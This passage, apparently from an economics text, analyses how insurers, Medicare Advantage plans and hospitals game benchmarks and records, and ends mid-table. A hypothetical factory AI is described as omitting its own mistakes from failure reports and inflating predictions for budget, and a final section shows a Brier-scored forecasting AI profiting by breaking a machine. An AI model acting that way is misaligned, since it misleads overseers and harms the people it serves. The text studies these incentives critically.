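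Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer does more than restore the care its customers would have taken without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz see several obstacles to this, one of which is that an insurer can pay to make customers safer and then lose them to rivals. According to Avraham and Porat, Abraham and Schwarcz present evidence that insurers reduce loss prevention overall.

Liability insurance for company directors and senior managers covers them against lawsuits over how they run the company, but insurers do almost nothing to monitor the companies. Avraham and Porat explain that warning a director about a risk can make things worse, because a director who knew about the risk is easier to blame if something goes wrong. An insurer may therefore prefer that directors not know about it.

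Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurance, one of their favourite examples, as a striking case of insurers reducing harm, sometimes by demanding more than the law does. Avraham and Porat reply that insurers have an unusual interest in preventing pollution claims because these can be enormous, and that it would be wrong to expect the same effort for small and medium losses. This is consistent with the studies that Trout cites, in which insurance had more effect on disasters than on routine pollution.

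### Moving the loss to someone else

Avraham and Porat's main objection is that people mistake a fall in insurers' costs for a fall in harm. They argue that apparent loss prevention is often loss shifting.

Denying a valid claim is the most obvious way to shift a loss, but refusing to pay can also serve the legitimate purpose of preventing losses. For example, if a burglary policy does not pay when the owner left the door unlocked, customers who know this will lock their doors, and there will be fewer burglaries. If the insurer hides the condition in the small print, customers will behave as before, and the only effect is that some victims receive nothing. In 1975 the Supreme Court of Iowa held that a policy is unconscionable if it violates the customer's reasonable expectations, and that courts should read it as an ordinary person would.

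A similar problem arises when insurers check an application only after the customer makes a claim. If they find a serious falsehood, they can cancel the policy and pay nothing. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice because it discourages lying and costs much less than investigating every applicant in advance. They accept that an insurer might deliberately ask vague questions so that it can find mistakes later, but they think the courts can deal with the worst offenders. However, the courts protect only customers who can afford to sue, and a customer whose house has just burned down may settle for very little.

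Insurers sometimes shift losses onto people who never bought a policy. Laws in some American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, and insurance executives have helped lead programmes that encourage doctors to apologise. Avraham and Porat report that these laws reduced hospitals' payments to victims by 60%, or roughly $32,000 to $73,000 per case, because patients who receive an apology are more willing to settle. They argue that doctors become less careful as a result, because their mistakes cost less.

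The 60% figure measures payments, not injuries. An apology may comfort a patient who would otherwise have sued out of anger, in which case the lower payment partly reflects a smaller harm. An apology may also be a sales technique. Avraham and Porat describe professional training in how to get the most effective apology at the lowest cost, and cite scholars who think that some patients later regret settling. We can't tell from falling payments alone which explanation is right, or whether hospitals became more dangerous.

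Dashboard cameras also have mixed effects. Avraham and Porat point out that drivers can produce the footage when the other driver was at fault and say the camera was broken when they were. A driver who can do this has less reason to be careful. But cameras also expose fraud. Siegelman describes a British video in which a man shoves his motorcycle into a slow-moving car, beats his head against the windscreen and collapses in apparent agony, then runs away when the driver mentions her camera.

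Advice to employers can also shift a loss. Employers are more exposed when the harasser is a supervisor, and in *Vance v. Ball State* the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of "supervisor". Talesh, cited by Avraham and Porat, found that insurers explaining the decision to their customers mainly gave advice on avoiding liability and defending claims. A company that follows this advice may pay less without reducing harassment, leaving the employees who are harassed to bear more of the loss.

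### When insurance attracts criminals

Insurance can also lead outsiders to cause losses, which Siegelman calls "third-party moral hazard". In Sicily, for example, criminals took out policies in the names of homeless people and drug addicts and then inflicted gruesome injuries on them to collect the money.

Kidnap insurance, the most discussed case, covers ransoms and related costs, so kidnappers may expect more money from an insured victim. Italy banned ransom payments in 1991. Avraham and Porat report 653 kidnappings there from 1969 to 1991 (nearly 30 a year) and 38 in the seven years after the ban (between five and six a year).

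We can learn little about insurance from this large fall, because the ban applied to ransoms, including those families paid themselves, and an average over more than 20 years cannot show whether kidnappings were already declining. Avraham and Porat do not treat the figures as proof that insurance causes kidnapping, and Siegelman concedes that the evidence is not robust by the standards of modern social science.

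Kidnap insurers take precautions, such as making many policies void if customers tell kidnappers they are insured. Anja Shortland, who has studied this market extensively, concludes that insurers act together, much like a cartel, to stop ransoms from rising too far. Avraham and Porat conjecture that insurers also stop ransoms from falling too low, because low ransoms would reduce demand for cover. They find it suspicious that insurers concentrate on negotiating ransoms when they could do more to prevent kidnappings or rescue victims, and that insurers pay despite US government policy against concessions.

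Most of this has a simpler explanation. Families want kidnapped relatives back and would not buy insurance from a company that refused to pay ransoms. Refusing would mostly protect future victims, many of whom would be insured elsewhere or not at all. Each insurer therefore has a reason to pay, even if all of them would prefer fewer kidnappings.

Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's files until the company pays, raises the same issue on a larger scale. Avraham and Porat report that attacks rose by 300% in 2020 and argue that insurers' payments help fund further attacks. They also complain that few policies required customers to have security software or an audit. Insurers have since become stricter. In 2026 Trout reported that they continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses and broadly agree on certain requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for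 more than a password.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and forced them to raise premiums sharply. This does not fit well with the idea that insurers encouraged ransomware to sell more policies, since they would usually have seen the claims coming if they had. Still, Avraham and Porat's more modest point, that a payment to free one customer's files can finance an attack on someone else, does not depend on anyone's intentions.

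### Do insurers want risks to persist?

Avraham and Porat's most ambitious claim is that insurers as a group would like somewhat more risk in society than is best for everyone else. A single insurer gains when its own customers have fewer accidents this year, but the whole industry would disappear if nobody had accidents. Insurers would not want as much risk as possible, because extreme losses could bankrupt them and very common ones would drive customers away. This resembles the earlier theoretical result that a monopolist's profit peaks at an intermediate probability of loss.

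No single insurer can control the outcome, so the argument requires insurers to act together. In the United States they have unusual freedom to do so, partly because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts them from much of federal competition law. Insurers' fees also provided about half the budget of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts model laws for the states, towards the end of the twentieth century. Avraham and Porat also cite a study by Tenekedjieva of 271 state insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. After leaving office, 38% went to work in the industry, and these commissioners had generally been laxer regulators than those who did not.

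These facts show that insurers can influence the rules, but not that they use their influence to keep the world dangerous. Avraham and Porat argue that they do, mainly by citing how insurers have responded to new technology. In each case, what insurers did is a separate question from why they may have done it.

| Technology | What insurers or their groups did | Motive that Avraham and Porat suggest | Another possible motive |
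| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars | Asked US regulators for more rules and more data, and opposed letting General Motors leave out high-beam headlights | Fewer crashes could shrink car insurance by an estimated 60% by 2050 | Doubts about an unproven technology |
| Airbags and seat belts | Fought in court for airbags but gave seat belts only lukewarm support | Insurers write off cars after an airbag inflates, so airbags replace unpredictable injury claims with more predictable claims for cars | Airbags also protect people who forget to buckle up |
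| Genetic tests | Limited doctors' ability to order tests for a cancer-related gene, and opposed a law against using test results in decisions about cover | Tests help people avoid illness, which reduces the need for cover | Fear that people who learn they are at high risk will buy cover while healthy people drop it |

The headlight complaint is the most suggestive item, because a car that steers by radar and laser doesn't need high beams. Avraham and Porat also mention quotes of up to $10,000 a year to insure a Tesla, compared with about $4,000 for other luxury cars. But the Teslas on sale at the time still needed a driver, and the high premiums may simply reflect expensive claims.

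The airbag case fits the theory badly. Insurers fought for a device that reduces injuries, and Trout credits their campaign with helping to cut American road deaths per mile by 90% over the twentieth century. Even if they chose airbags over seat belts for selfish reasons, they were trying to make their losses more predictable, not to increase injuries.

Avraham and Porat decline to judge whether insurers increase risks intentionally, and they accept that sincere fear about the market's stability may explain the opposition to genetic testing. Elsewhere they write as though the intention were clear, but their evidence better supports the cautious version. Lobbying for stricter tests of driverless cars is weak evidence of a wish to keep roads dangerous, since people with no stake in insurance have asked for the same thing. Legislators can still treat insurers' testimony about such technology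 with some care without settling the question of motive.

### Cyber insurance and missing information

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and stolen data. Many people hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and reward customers who adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but did little to improve security.

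Part of the difficulty was measuring a company's security. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, so they could ask whether a company encrypted its data but could not tell whether it did so properly. Most therefore set prices by a company's revenue and industry. These prices may be accurate enough to keep the insurer solvent, but a company that improves its security still pays the same premium.

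Insurers could also reduce their claims substantially by making lawsuits over data breaches harder to win. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and many of those people sued. By 2015, according to a survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, a company that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach.

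After a breach, a company normally hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. Their report would help the company fix the weakness, but it could also help a plaintiff prove that the company was careless. Trout reports that insurers sometimes provide lawyers who prevent the specialists from sharing their findings with the company itself. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed information about incidents for the same reason.

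This conceals the cause of the breach, even if the breach itself is public. The company may therefore leave the weakness in place, and other companies cannot learn from the mistake. The insurer also loses information that would improve its predictions. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute insurers' difficulty in predicting cyber losses to poor data and to attackers who keep changing their methods. But an insurer gets the full benefit of winning its current lawsuit, while it would share the benefit of better knowledge about attacks with its rivals.

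The factory's owner could have the same problem if the AI system that runs the machines also investigates their breakdowns. The system might record every failure accurately but leave out the mistakes that would count against it.

Schwarcz and Wolff favour compulsory reporting, and so does Trout, though they disagree about much else. Trout says that breach-notification and disclosure rules have made it harder for insurers and their customers to conceal embarrassing incidents, and that both now put more effort into preventing harm. In 2022 the United States passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government, ten years after the experts met to discuss how insurers might solve the problem.

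### What happens when customers leave

Even an insurer that wants to prevent losses may not keep a customer long enough to benefit, as in the earlier example of rewiring a building. *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023) tested this idea in American health insurance.

Li studied the health insurance exchanges, where people without coverage from an employer or the government buy their own policies, usually for a year at a time. Insurers there can remind people to get vaccinations or cancer screening, and can pay doctors a bonus for providing them. The benefits may take years to arrive, but on average an insurer keeps only 53% of its customers from one year to the next. If the same share stayed every year, an insurer could expect only 28% of any savings that arrived two years later.

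Simply comparing insurers with high and low turnover would be misleading, because a badly run insurer might both neglect prevention and drive customers away. Li therefore looked for departures that insurers didn't cause, using the fact that many people leave the exchanges when they find a job with health insurance. Li combined national hiring trends in each industry with each state's mix of industries. If hotels are hiring across the country, for example, insurers in a state with many hotel workers should lose more customers than insurers elsewhere, however well they treat them.

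Li found that when turnover rose by one percentage point, insurers spent $5.31 less on prevention per customer, and the share of eligible people who received preventive care fell by 0.78 percentage points. For comparison, insurers in Utah, which Li studied in more detail, spent about $106 per customer. The method assumes that hiring affects prevention only by changing turnover. If people who find jobs are unusually likely to go for check-ups, some of the effect may come from a change in which customers remain. Even so, this is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

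Li then used a model of the Utah market to estimate what would happen if one insurer replaced two. Spending on prevention roughly tripled, to more than $300 per customer, and average medical costs fell by between $167 and $406 per person. But a monopolist can also charge more. Depending on assumptions about its costs and customers, premiums fell by as much as 2.9% or rose by as much as 26.5%, and customers could end up slightly better or worse off.

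Requiring every insurer to spend a minimum amount on prevention worked better in the model. With a minimum of up to $190 per customer, medical costs and premiums fell and insurers' profits rose. Without such a rule, insurers spend too little because each would prefer to let its rivals pay for prevention and then attract their healthier customers. These are simulations that rely on medical studies for how much money prevention saves. The result is plausible because even a monopolist eventually loses its customers, most of them to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

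### When insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard

Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and increases it in others. He first considers whether companies would take too little care without insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only weaken its incentives. An insurer has more room to improve matters if the company could not pay for all the damage it might do, if rivals would copy its safety research, or if its managers ignore disasters they have never experienced.

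Whether an insurer works to prevent losses depends partly on the size of the policy. A $5,000 inspection makes sense for a chemical plant but not for a corner shop. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers also tend to do better at prevention, as do *mutuals*, which are owned by their policyholders. If a mutual spends money on safety research, its owners benefit from both lower claims and safer workplaces. Nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals.

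Competition can discourage this effort, as in Li's model of health insurance. Trout cites similar evidence from Switzerland, where insurers with a monopoly on housing insurance invested more in preventing losses.

However, a monopoly in liability insurance can be harmful if courts judge a company by what is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has a reason to keep standards low, because a safer method would make every customer who hadn't adopted it look negligent. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. This leaves less to argue about in court, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment than hiring lawyers.

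Insurers also need to learn about losses soon enough to respond. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often sued decades later, when it was too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behaviour. Rare disasters are a smaller problem when insurers know what they are covering. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, which was roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Insurers did much worse with terrorism, which they had barely considered before the attacks of September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion.

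Trout does not try to measure how much each factor matters, and built the framework from many of the same cases it explains. The framework is more useful for comparing two proposed schemes than for predicting how many accidents either would prevent.

Trout applies the framework to the developers of the most advanced AI systems and concludes that insurance could make them considerably safer. These developers are racing one another, their safety research benefits competitors, and a large enough disaster could cost more than they can pay. Trout proposes making a few leading developers buy at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover, ideally from a mutual they jointly own, and barring them from using their own subsidiaries as insurers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but finished the research before joining, and the company did not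 fund it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance, with prices based on a company's size and industry, and would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports. Trout replies that even crude premiums would rise as a developer deployed its systems more widely, which would discourage reckless growth. However, such premiums would not fall if a developer made a given system safer. In January 2026, Trout also reported that leading developers could not buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced.

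## Health-care payments tied to predicted outcomes

An insurer or hospital whose pay depends on the gap between a predicted and an actual result can improve that gap in three ways. It can change the outcome, for example by keeping patients well. It can change the record, so that a bad result goes uncounted. Or it can change the benchmark, which is the prediction the result is compared with, as the factory's AI system would if it predicted $140,000 of breakdowns to get a larger budget. Two large US health programmes have given insurers and hospitals reasons to do all three.

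### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in its annual review, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), that about 35 million people, or 55% of those eligible, had chosen Medicare Advantage by 2025.

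A flat payment would encourage insurers to avoid sick people, so the government pays more for members who are likely to cost more. A statistical model uses each member's age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts to produce a *risk score*, the member's expected cost relative to the average in traditional Medicare. The payment is a base rate multiplied by this score. Diagnoses from one year determine the payment for the next.

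MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. The insurer received $6,726 a year for his age and sex and another $1,284 for a diagnosis of diabetes without complications, for a total of $8,010. If his records had also shown vascular disease, the insurer would have received another $3,620, or $11,630 in all.

The insurer keeps whatever it does not spend, so it has a reason to avoid wasteful treatment and, up to a point, to prevent illness. But a disease that never develops does not raise the next year's payment. If vascular disease costs $3,620 a year to treat, preventing a case saves the insurer money only until the payment would have risen to cover the treatment. Recording a case that already exists brings in $3,620 at very little cost.

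### Raising the prediction

Insurers find more diagnoses by sending nurses to members' homes to assess their health and by paying doctors to confirm conditions that the insurer's own data suggest. They also conduct *chart reviews*, in which staff search medical records for conditions the doctor did not report when billing. According to KFF Health News, federal investigators found that more than 99% of the chart reviews they examined added diagnoses. Reviews meant to make the records accurate would presumably have removed more diagnoses.

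MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought Medicare Advantage insurers about $24 billion in 2023. Chart reviews and health assessments together accounted for about $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to these insurers.

Some insurers buy the doctors' practices. MedPAC cites research by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined corporate primary-care practices, many of which share in insurers' payments. Their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five. The patients probably had not become a third sicker, because they did not use more care and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

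Many of the added diagnoses are nevertheless true. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little reason to list every condition a patient has. The model's prices are based on those incomplete records. Some 80-year-old men in traditional Medicare have vascular disease that no doctor recorded, and the cost of treating them is already part of the $6,726 for being an 80-year-old man. An insurer that records every case therefore gets paid for part of that cost twice, even if every diagnosis is correct.

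Extra diagnoses also help an insurer to compete. Each insurer submits a bid for covering an average member, and the government sets a ceiling for each county, which it adjusts for the members' risk scores. An insurer that bids below the ceiling gets part of the difference as a *rebate*, which it must use mainly for extra benefits such as dental care or lower charges. MedPAC illustrates this with three imaginary plans whose members are equally healthy and cost $900 a month each:

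| Plan | Risk score | Ceiling after adjustment | Amount below the ceiling | Rebate for extra benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality, ordinary coding | 0.97 | $923 | $23 | $15 |
| Average quality, intensive coding | 1.03 | $981 | $81 | $52 |
| Top quality, ordinary coding | 0.97 | $970 | $70 | $49 |

The plan that codes diagnoses intensively can offer slightly better benefits than the plan with the top quality rating, even though the top-rated plan is rewarded with a higher payment ceiling. An honest insurer may therefore have to copy its rivals' coding or lose members to them.

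### Measuring the effect of coding

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates how much coding affects risk scores by tracking the average score of whole counties. Comparing scores directly between private insurers and traditional Medicare would mix the effect of coding with differences in health, because people who choose a private insurer may be healthier or sicker than those who don't. Switching to a private insurer doesn't change the health of a county's older population, so if the county's average score rises as more people switch, the likely reason is that private insurers record more diagnoses.

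Suppose everyone in a county would have a risk score of 1.0 under traditional Medicare, and private insurers' coding adds 10% to their members' scores. With 20% of people in private plans, the county's average score is 1.02. If that share grows to 30%, the average rises to 1.03, no matter who switches.

Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans get risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and medical providers were more closely integrated. The estimate would be wrong if private plans grew fastest in counties where people were getting sicker. But a diagnosis doesn't affect the score until a year later, and scores rose about a year after private plans grew.

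MedPAC now estimates that the government will spend $76 billion (14%) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this. Risk scores are about 10% too high before the 5.9% cut that the law requires for all Medicare Advantage scores, and about 4% too high after it. The cut is the same for every insurer, so it penalises those that code least.

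A larger part, $57 billion, comes from *favourable selection*: private plans attract people who would cost less than their risk scores predict, even before any extra coding. Some people with a given set of illnesses simply see doctors less often. An insurer can encourage this through the design of its plan, for example with a limited choice of hospitals that puts off heavy users of care. It then gains from the gap without altering anyone's health or diagnoses. (Without selection and coding, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.)

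Insurers dispute these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. The MedPAC commission compares people who match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution, and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. If private insurers' members are sicker than the people they are compared with, this method counts their extra illness as a coding effect.

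As a partial check, a study by Oseran and colleagues that MedPAC cites used laboratory tests to compare people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. Diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. But a different study found that insurers' payment data listed obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare's did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. So some of the difference is real illness, while for obesity and kidney disease most of it seems to come from recording. The industry's lower figure also covers only coding, so accepting it would not change the larger estimate for selection.

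### Changing the payment rules

The government has responded partly by making the model harder to exploit. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a version that drops some diagnoses that private insurers recorded unusually often, and sets the same payment for diabetes with or without complications. MedPAC estimates that this reduced the coding difference from 17% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. The change presumably also makes the model worse at predicting real differences in cost, since complicated diabetes is more expensive to treat.

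Starting in 2027, CMS will also stop counting diagnoses from *unlinked* chart reviews, meaning reviews that the insurer has not tied to a particular visit or treatment, except for people who have just switched insurers (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). KFF Health News reports that the agency drafted a similar restriction in 2014 and dropped it after what one official called an "uproar" from the industry.

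CMS expects the new rule to lower payments by 1.53%, but expects continuing changes in coding and membership to raise risk scores by 2.5% in the same year. It decided not to update the model with more recent data, to give insurers time to adjust to the latest version.

Audits look for diagnoses that the medical records do not support. Federal inspectors who examined high-risk diagnoses at 30 or more insurance contracts found no support for 70% of them. Stroke diagnoses that appeared on only one doctor's record and no hospital record were wrong 96% of the time, usually because the patient had suffered the stroke years earlier. The inspectors chose diagnoses that looked suspicious, so these figures don't apply to diagnoses in general. Audits of two plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare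 Advantage plans of upcoding*). KFF Health News reports that the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting wrongdoing, over allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses.

An audit deters little if the insurer repays only the overpayments found in the auditors' sample. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members and collects $1,000 too much for each. If auditors sample 201 of them, the insurer owes $201,000 and keeps the rest of the $50 million. A 2023 rule would have let the government apply the sample's error rate to the other members, but Humana sued and a court struck the rule down in September 2025. In November 2026 the government proposed new audit rules, which it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

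### The penalty for readmissions

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, applies a similar comparison to hospitals. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients too often return as inpatients within 30 days of going home. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions. The largest penalty is now 3% of a hospital's basic payments for all its Medicare inpatients.

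For each condition, Medicare calculates

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

The expected number is how many readmissions an average hospital would have with the same patients, given their ages and recorded illnesses. The "predicted" number is the hospital's actual readmissions, adjusted towards the average because a small hospital may have had a few unlucky cases. Originally, a ratio of predicted to expected readmissions above 1 meant a penalty. Medicare now compares each hospital with others that treat a similar share of poor patients.

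Suppose a hospital has 50 readmissions where an average hospital would have 44, and the adjustment moves its figure halfway to the average. The hospital could then lower its ratio in any of these ways:

| What the hospital does | Recorded readmissions | Expected | Predicted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 44 | 47 | 1.07 |
| Prevents four readmissions with better follow-up care | 46 | 44 | 45 | 1.02 |
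| Classifies four returning patients as "under observation" | 46 | 44 | 45 | 1.02 |
| Records more illnesses at the first admission | 50 | 48 | 49 | 1.02 |

Medicare counts patients under observation as outpatients, even if they spend the night in a hospital bed, so a return to the hospital for observation is not a readmission. Recording more illnesses helps a hospital only if it adds more diagnoses than other hospitals do, because Medicare regularly recalculates the expected numbers from all hospitals' data. This gives Medicare some protection against a general rise in recorded diagnoses, but a researcher who follows adjusted readmission rates over many years may not have that protection.

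### How far readmissions fell

Zuckerman and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2016) found that readmission rates for the three original conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. Most of the fall came between the law's passage in 2010 and the first penalties in 2012, which suggests that hospitals acted in anticipation of the penalties.

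Over the same period, the share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7% for the three conditions. Observation stays also became more common after other illnesses, and Zuckerman and colleagues found that the hospitals where these stays grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most. They concluded that relabelling did not explain the fall in readmissions, although the rise in observation stays was more than half as large (2.1 points against 3.7).

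Wadhera and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2019, counted every return to hospital within 30 days, including emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Total returns rose slightly between 2012 and 2015, because emergency visits and observation stays grew by more than readmissions fell. This doesn't prove that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed, since treating someone in a few hours may be better for the patient as well as cheaper.

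Adjusted readmission rates depend on how hospitals code diagnoses. In 2011 a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list 25 diagnoses, up from about ten. Patients immediately looked sicker on paper, so a given number of readmissions looked better after adjustment. Ody and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2019) calculated that this change accounted for 48% of the fall in adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2018) attributed roughly 60% of the fall to increases in recorded severity.

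This could have happened without any dishonesty by hospitals, because the old form had left illnesses out. Extra diagnoses also cannot change the raw number of readmissions, so these findings do not mean that half of the avoided readmissions were imaginary.

Ody and colleagues also noted that the targeted conditions started with higher readmission rates than the conditions or hospitals used for comparison, so they had more room to improve. When they also adjusted for this, the improvement in the targeted group was statistically indistinguishable from that in the comparison groups. The penalties may therefore have contributed little to the fall in readmissions.

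### The dispute over deaths

A patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission, so some worried that hospitals might avoid penalties by not readmitting patients who needed hospital care. Heart-failure patients seemed most at risk because they often deteriorate after discharge.

Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Cardiology*, studied 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals in a voluntary quality registry. After adjusting for patients' health, they found that readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once penalties began. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year from 31.3% to 36.3%.

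These increases are too large for the avoided readmissions to explain directly. For every 100 patients, there were 1.6 fewer readmissions and 1.4 more deaths, so nearly every avoided readmission would have had to cause a death within the month. The programme could have done harm in other ways, but a before-and-after comparison also includes the effect of any trend already under way.

Wadhera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA*, tried to account for such trends in a study of more than eight million Medicare hospital stays for heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia from 2005 to 2015. The death rate within 30 days of discharge for heart failure was already rising before the law passed, by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. The increase then grew to about 0.5 points per period. This acceleration was concentrated among patients who had not been readmitted, which is consistent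 with the critics' explanation.

However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase relative to the earlier trend when they counted deaths within 45 days of *admission*. The starting point matters because hospitals may send dying patients home or to a hospice sooner. More deaths then occur in the weeks after discharge instead of in the hospital, even if nobody dies earlier.

Khera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Network Open*, also found in Medicare data from 2006 to 2014 that the death rate after discharge for heart failure had risen, from 7.4% to 9.2%, while the death rate in hospital had fallen. But the monthly trend in deaths after discharge did not change when Congress announced the programme or when penalties began. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017), in *JAMA*, compared hospitals and found that those with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly better trends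 in deaths. The correlation for heart failure was only 0.066, so it offers little support for any benefit, but it is not what one would expect if cutting readmissions were killing many patients.

The evidence that the programme caused a large increase in deaths is therefore weak, though a small increase remains possible. Doctors increasingly treated milder heart failure outside hospital during these years, so the patients who were admitted may have become sicker in ways that billing data don't record. That would have made adjusted death rates look worse than they were, while more complete coding would have made them look better.

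### What the data can detect

Medicare Advantage insurers gain little from falsifying the record of what care costs, because they pay the real bills. They gain by raising the benchmark or by spending less, which may mean preventing illness or refusing treatment that members need. A hospital facing the readmissions penalty can gain from the outcome, the record and the benchmark. The available data expose some of these much better than others:

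| What changes | Medicare Advantage | Readmissions programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome | Hard to judge, because insurers' records of the care their members receive are incomplete | Claims and death records show what happened to patients, but not what would have happened without penalties |
| The record | Audits can find diagnoses that medical charts do not support | Counting emergency visits and observation stays reveals returns that the official measure omits |
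| The benchmark | Comparisons with traditional Medicare, prescriptions and laboratory tests reveal excess coding, including true diagnoses that an audit would accept | Raw readmission rates, and the sudden change in the number of diagnoses allowed, reveal the effect of coding |

Auditing each diagnosis cannot solve the benchmark problem in Medicare Advantage, because an accurate diagnosis can still lead to an excessive payment. Detecting the overpayment requires a comparison group whose doctors have less reason to add diagnoses. Traditional Medicare is an imperfect comparison, because some of its newer payment schemes also give doctors a reason to record more diagnoses, and it may become less typical of older Americans as more of them leave it.

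The readmissions programme has better records of outcomes but a worse comparison group. Congress applied it to most general hospitals at once and left out mainly small rural ones. If Congress had introduced the penalties at randomly chosen hospitals first, researchers could have compared deaths directly instead of arguing about trends.

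## Why a forecaster paid for accuracy may change the event

A forecaster paid for accuracy gains when events match its forecasts, whether the outcomes are good or bad. If it can influence an event, causing harm may be the easiest way to make its forecast correct. By contrast, a hospital facing Medicare's readmissions penalty always gains when its recorded readmissions fall.

### The Brier reward when the forecaster can act

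The *Brier reward* is a proper scoring rule that gives the forecaster 1 − (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one of the factory's machines has a 70% chance of failing, and the AI system reports 0.7. It receives 0.91 if the machine fails and 0.51 if it keeps running, so its expected reward is 0.79.

If *p* is the true probability and the forecaster reports it honestly, then

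expected reward = *p*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *p*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)

This is lowest, at 0.75, when *p* is one half, and it rises to 1 when the event is either certain or impossible.

For the machine with a 70% chance of failing, certainty adds 0.21 to the system's expected reward, whether the machine is sure to fail or sure to keep running. The system must raise the probability of failure by 0.3 to make failure certain, but lower it by 0.7 to rule failure out. Suppose we subtract 0.05 for the effort of each 0.1 change in probability. Breaking the machine then leaves a net gain of 0.06 (0.21 − 0.15), whereas saving it leaves a net loss of 0.14 (0.21 − 0.35).

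The same arithmetic favours prevention when the harm is rare. If a machine has a 5% chance of failing, making it safe means changing that probability by only 0.05, while making it certain to fail means changing it by 0.95. Most machines do not fail in most months, so this would be reassuring if breaking a machine were as hard as protecting it, but it is usually easier to guarantee a failure than to rule one out. A careful repair that reduces the risk from 5% to 2% raises the expected reward from 0.9525 to 0.9804, while loosening a bolt to guarantee a breakdown raises it to 1.

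### Acting after the forecast

So far the forecaster has acted first and reported afterwards. If it must commit to a report *q* before it acts, its expected reward is

1 − *q*² + *p*(2*q* − 1)

The reward now changes with *p* at the rate 2*q* − 1. After a report of 0.7 that rate is 0.4, so making the failure certain raises the expected reward from 0.79 to 0.91, while preventing it lowers the reward to 0.51. The forecaster gains only by bringing about the outcome it reported as more likely, so after a report below one half it gains by preventing the failure. After a report of exactly one half it gets 0.75 whether or not the failure happens, so it has no reason to influence the outcome.

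A forecaster who knows in advance that it will be able to act can do better still. It can report that the machine will certainly fail, break it, and collect the full reward of 1. Making the forecaster commit early therefore does not remove the incentive to interfere. (There are payment rules that never reward making the outcome worse for the principal, but the Brier reward is not one of them.)

An insurer with the power to set its price does best when the loss is uncertain. In the workshop example, its profit peaked when the chance of a fire was about 42%, where the Brier reward is 0.757, close to its minimum. A small change in the risk of fire therefore affects the insurer and the forecaster differently:

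| Who is predicting the fire | If the risk is now 5% | If the risk is now 70% |
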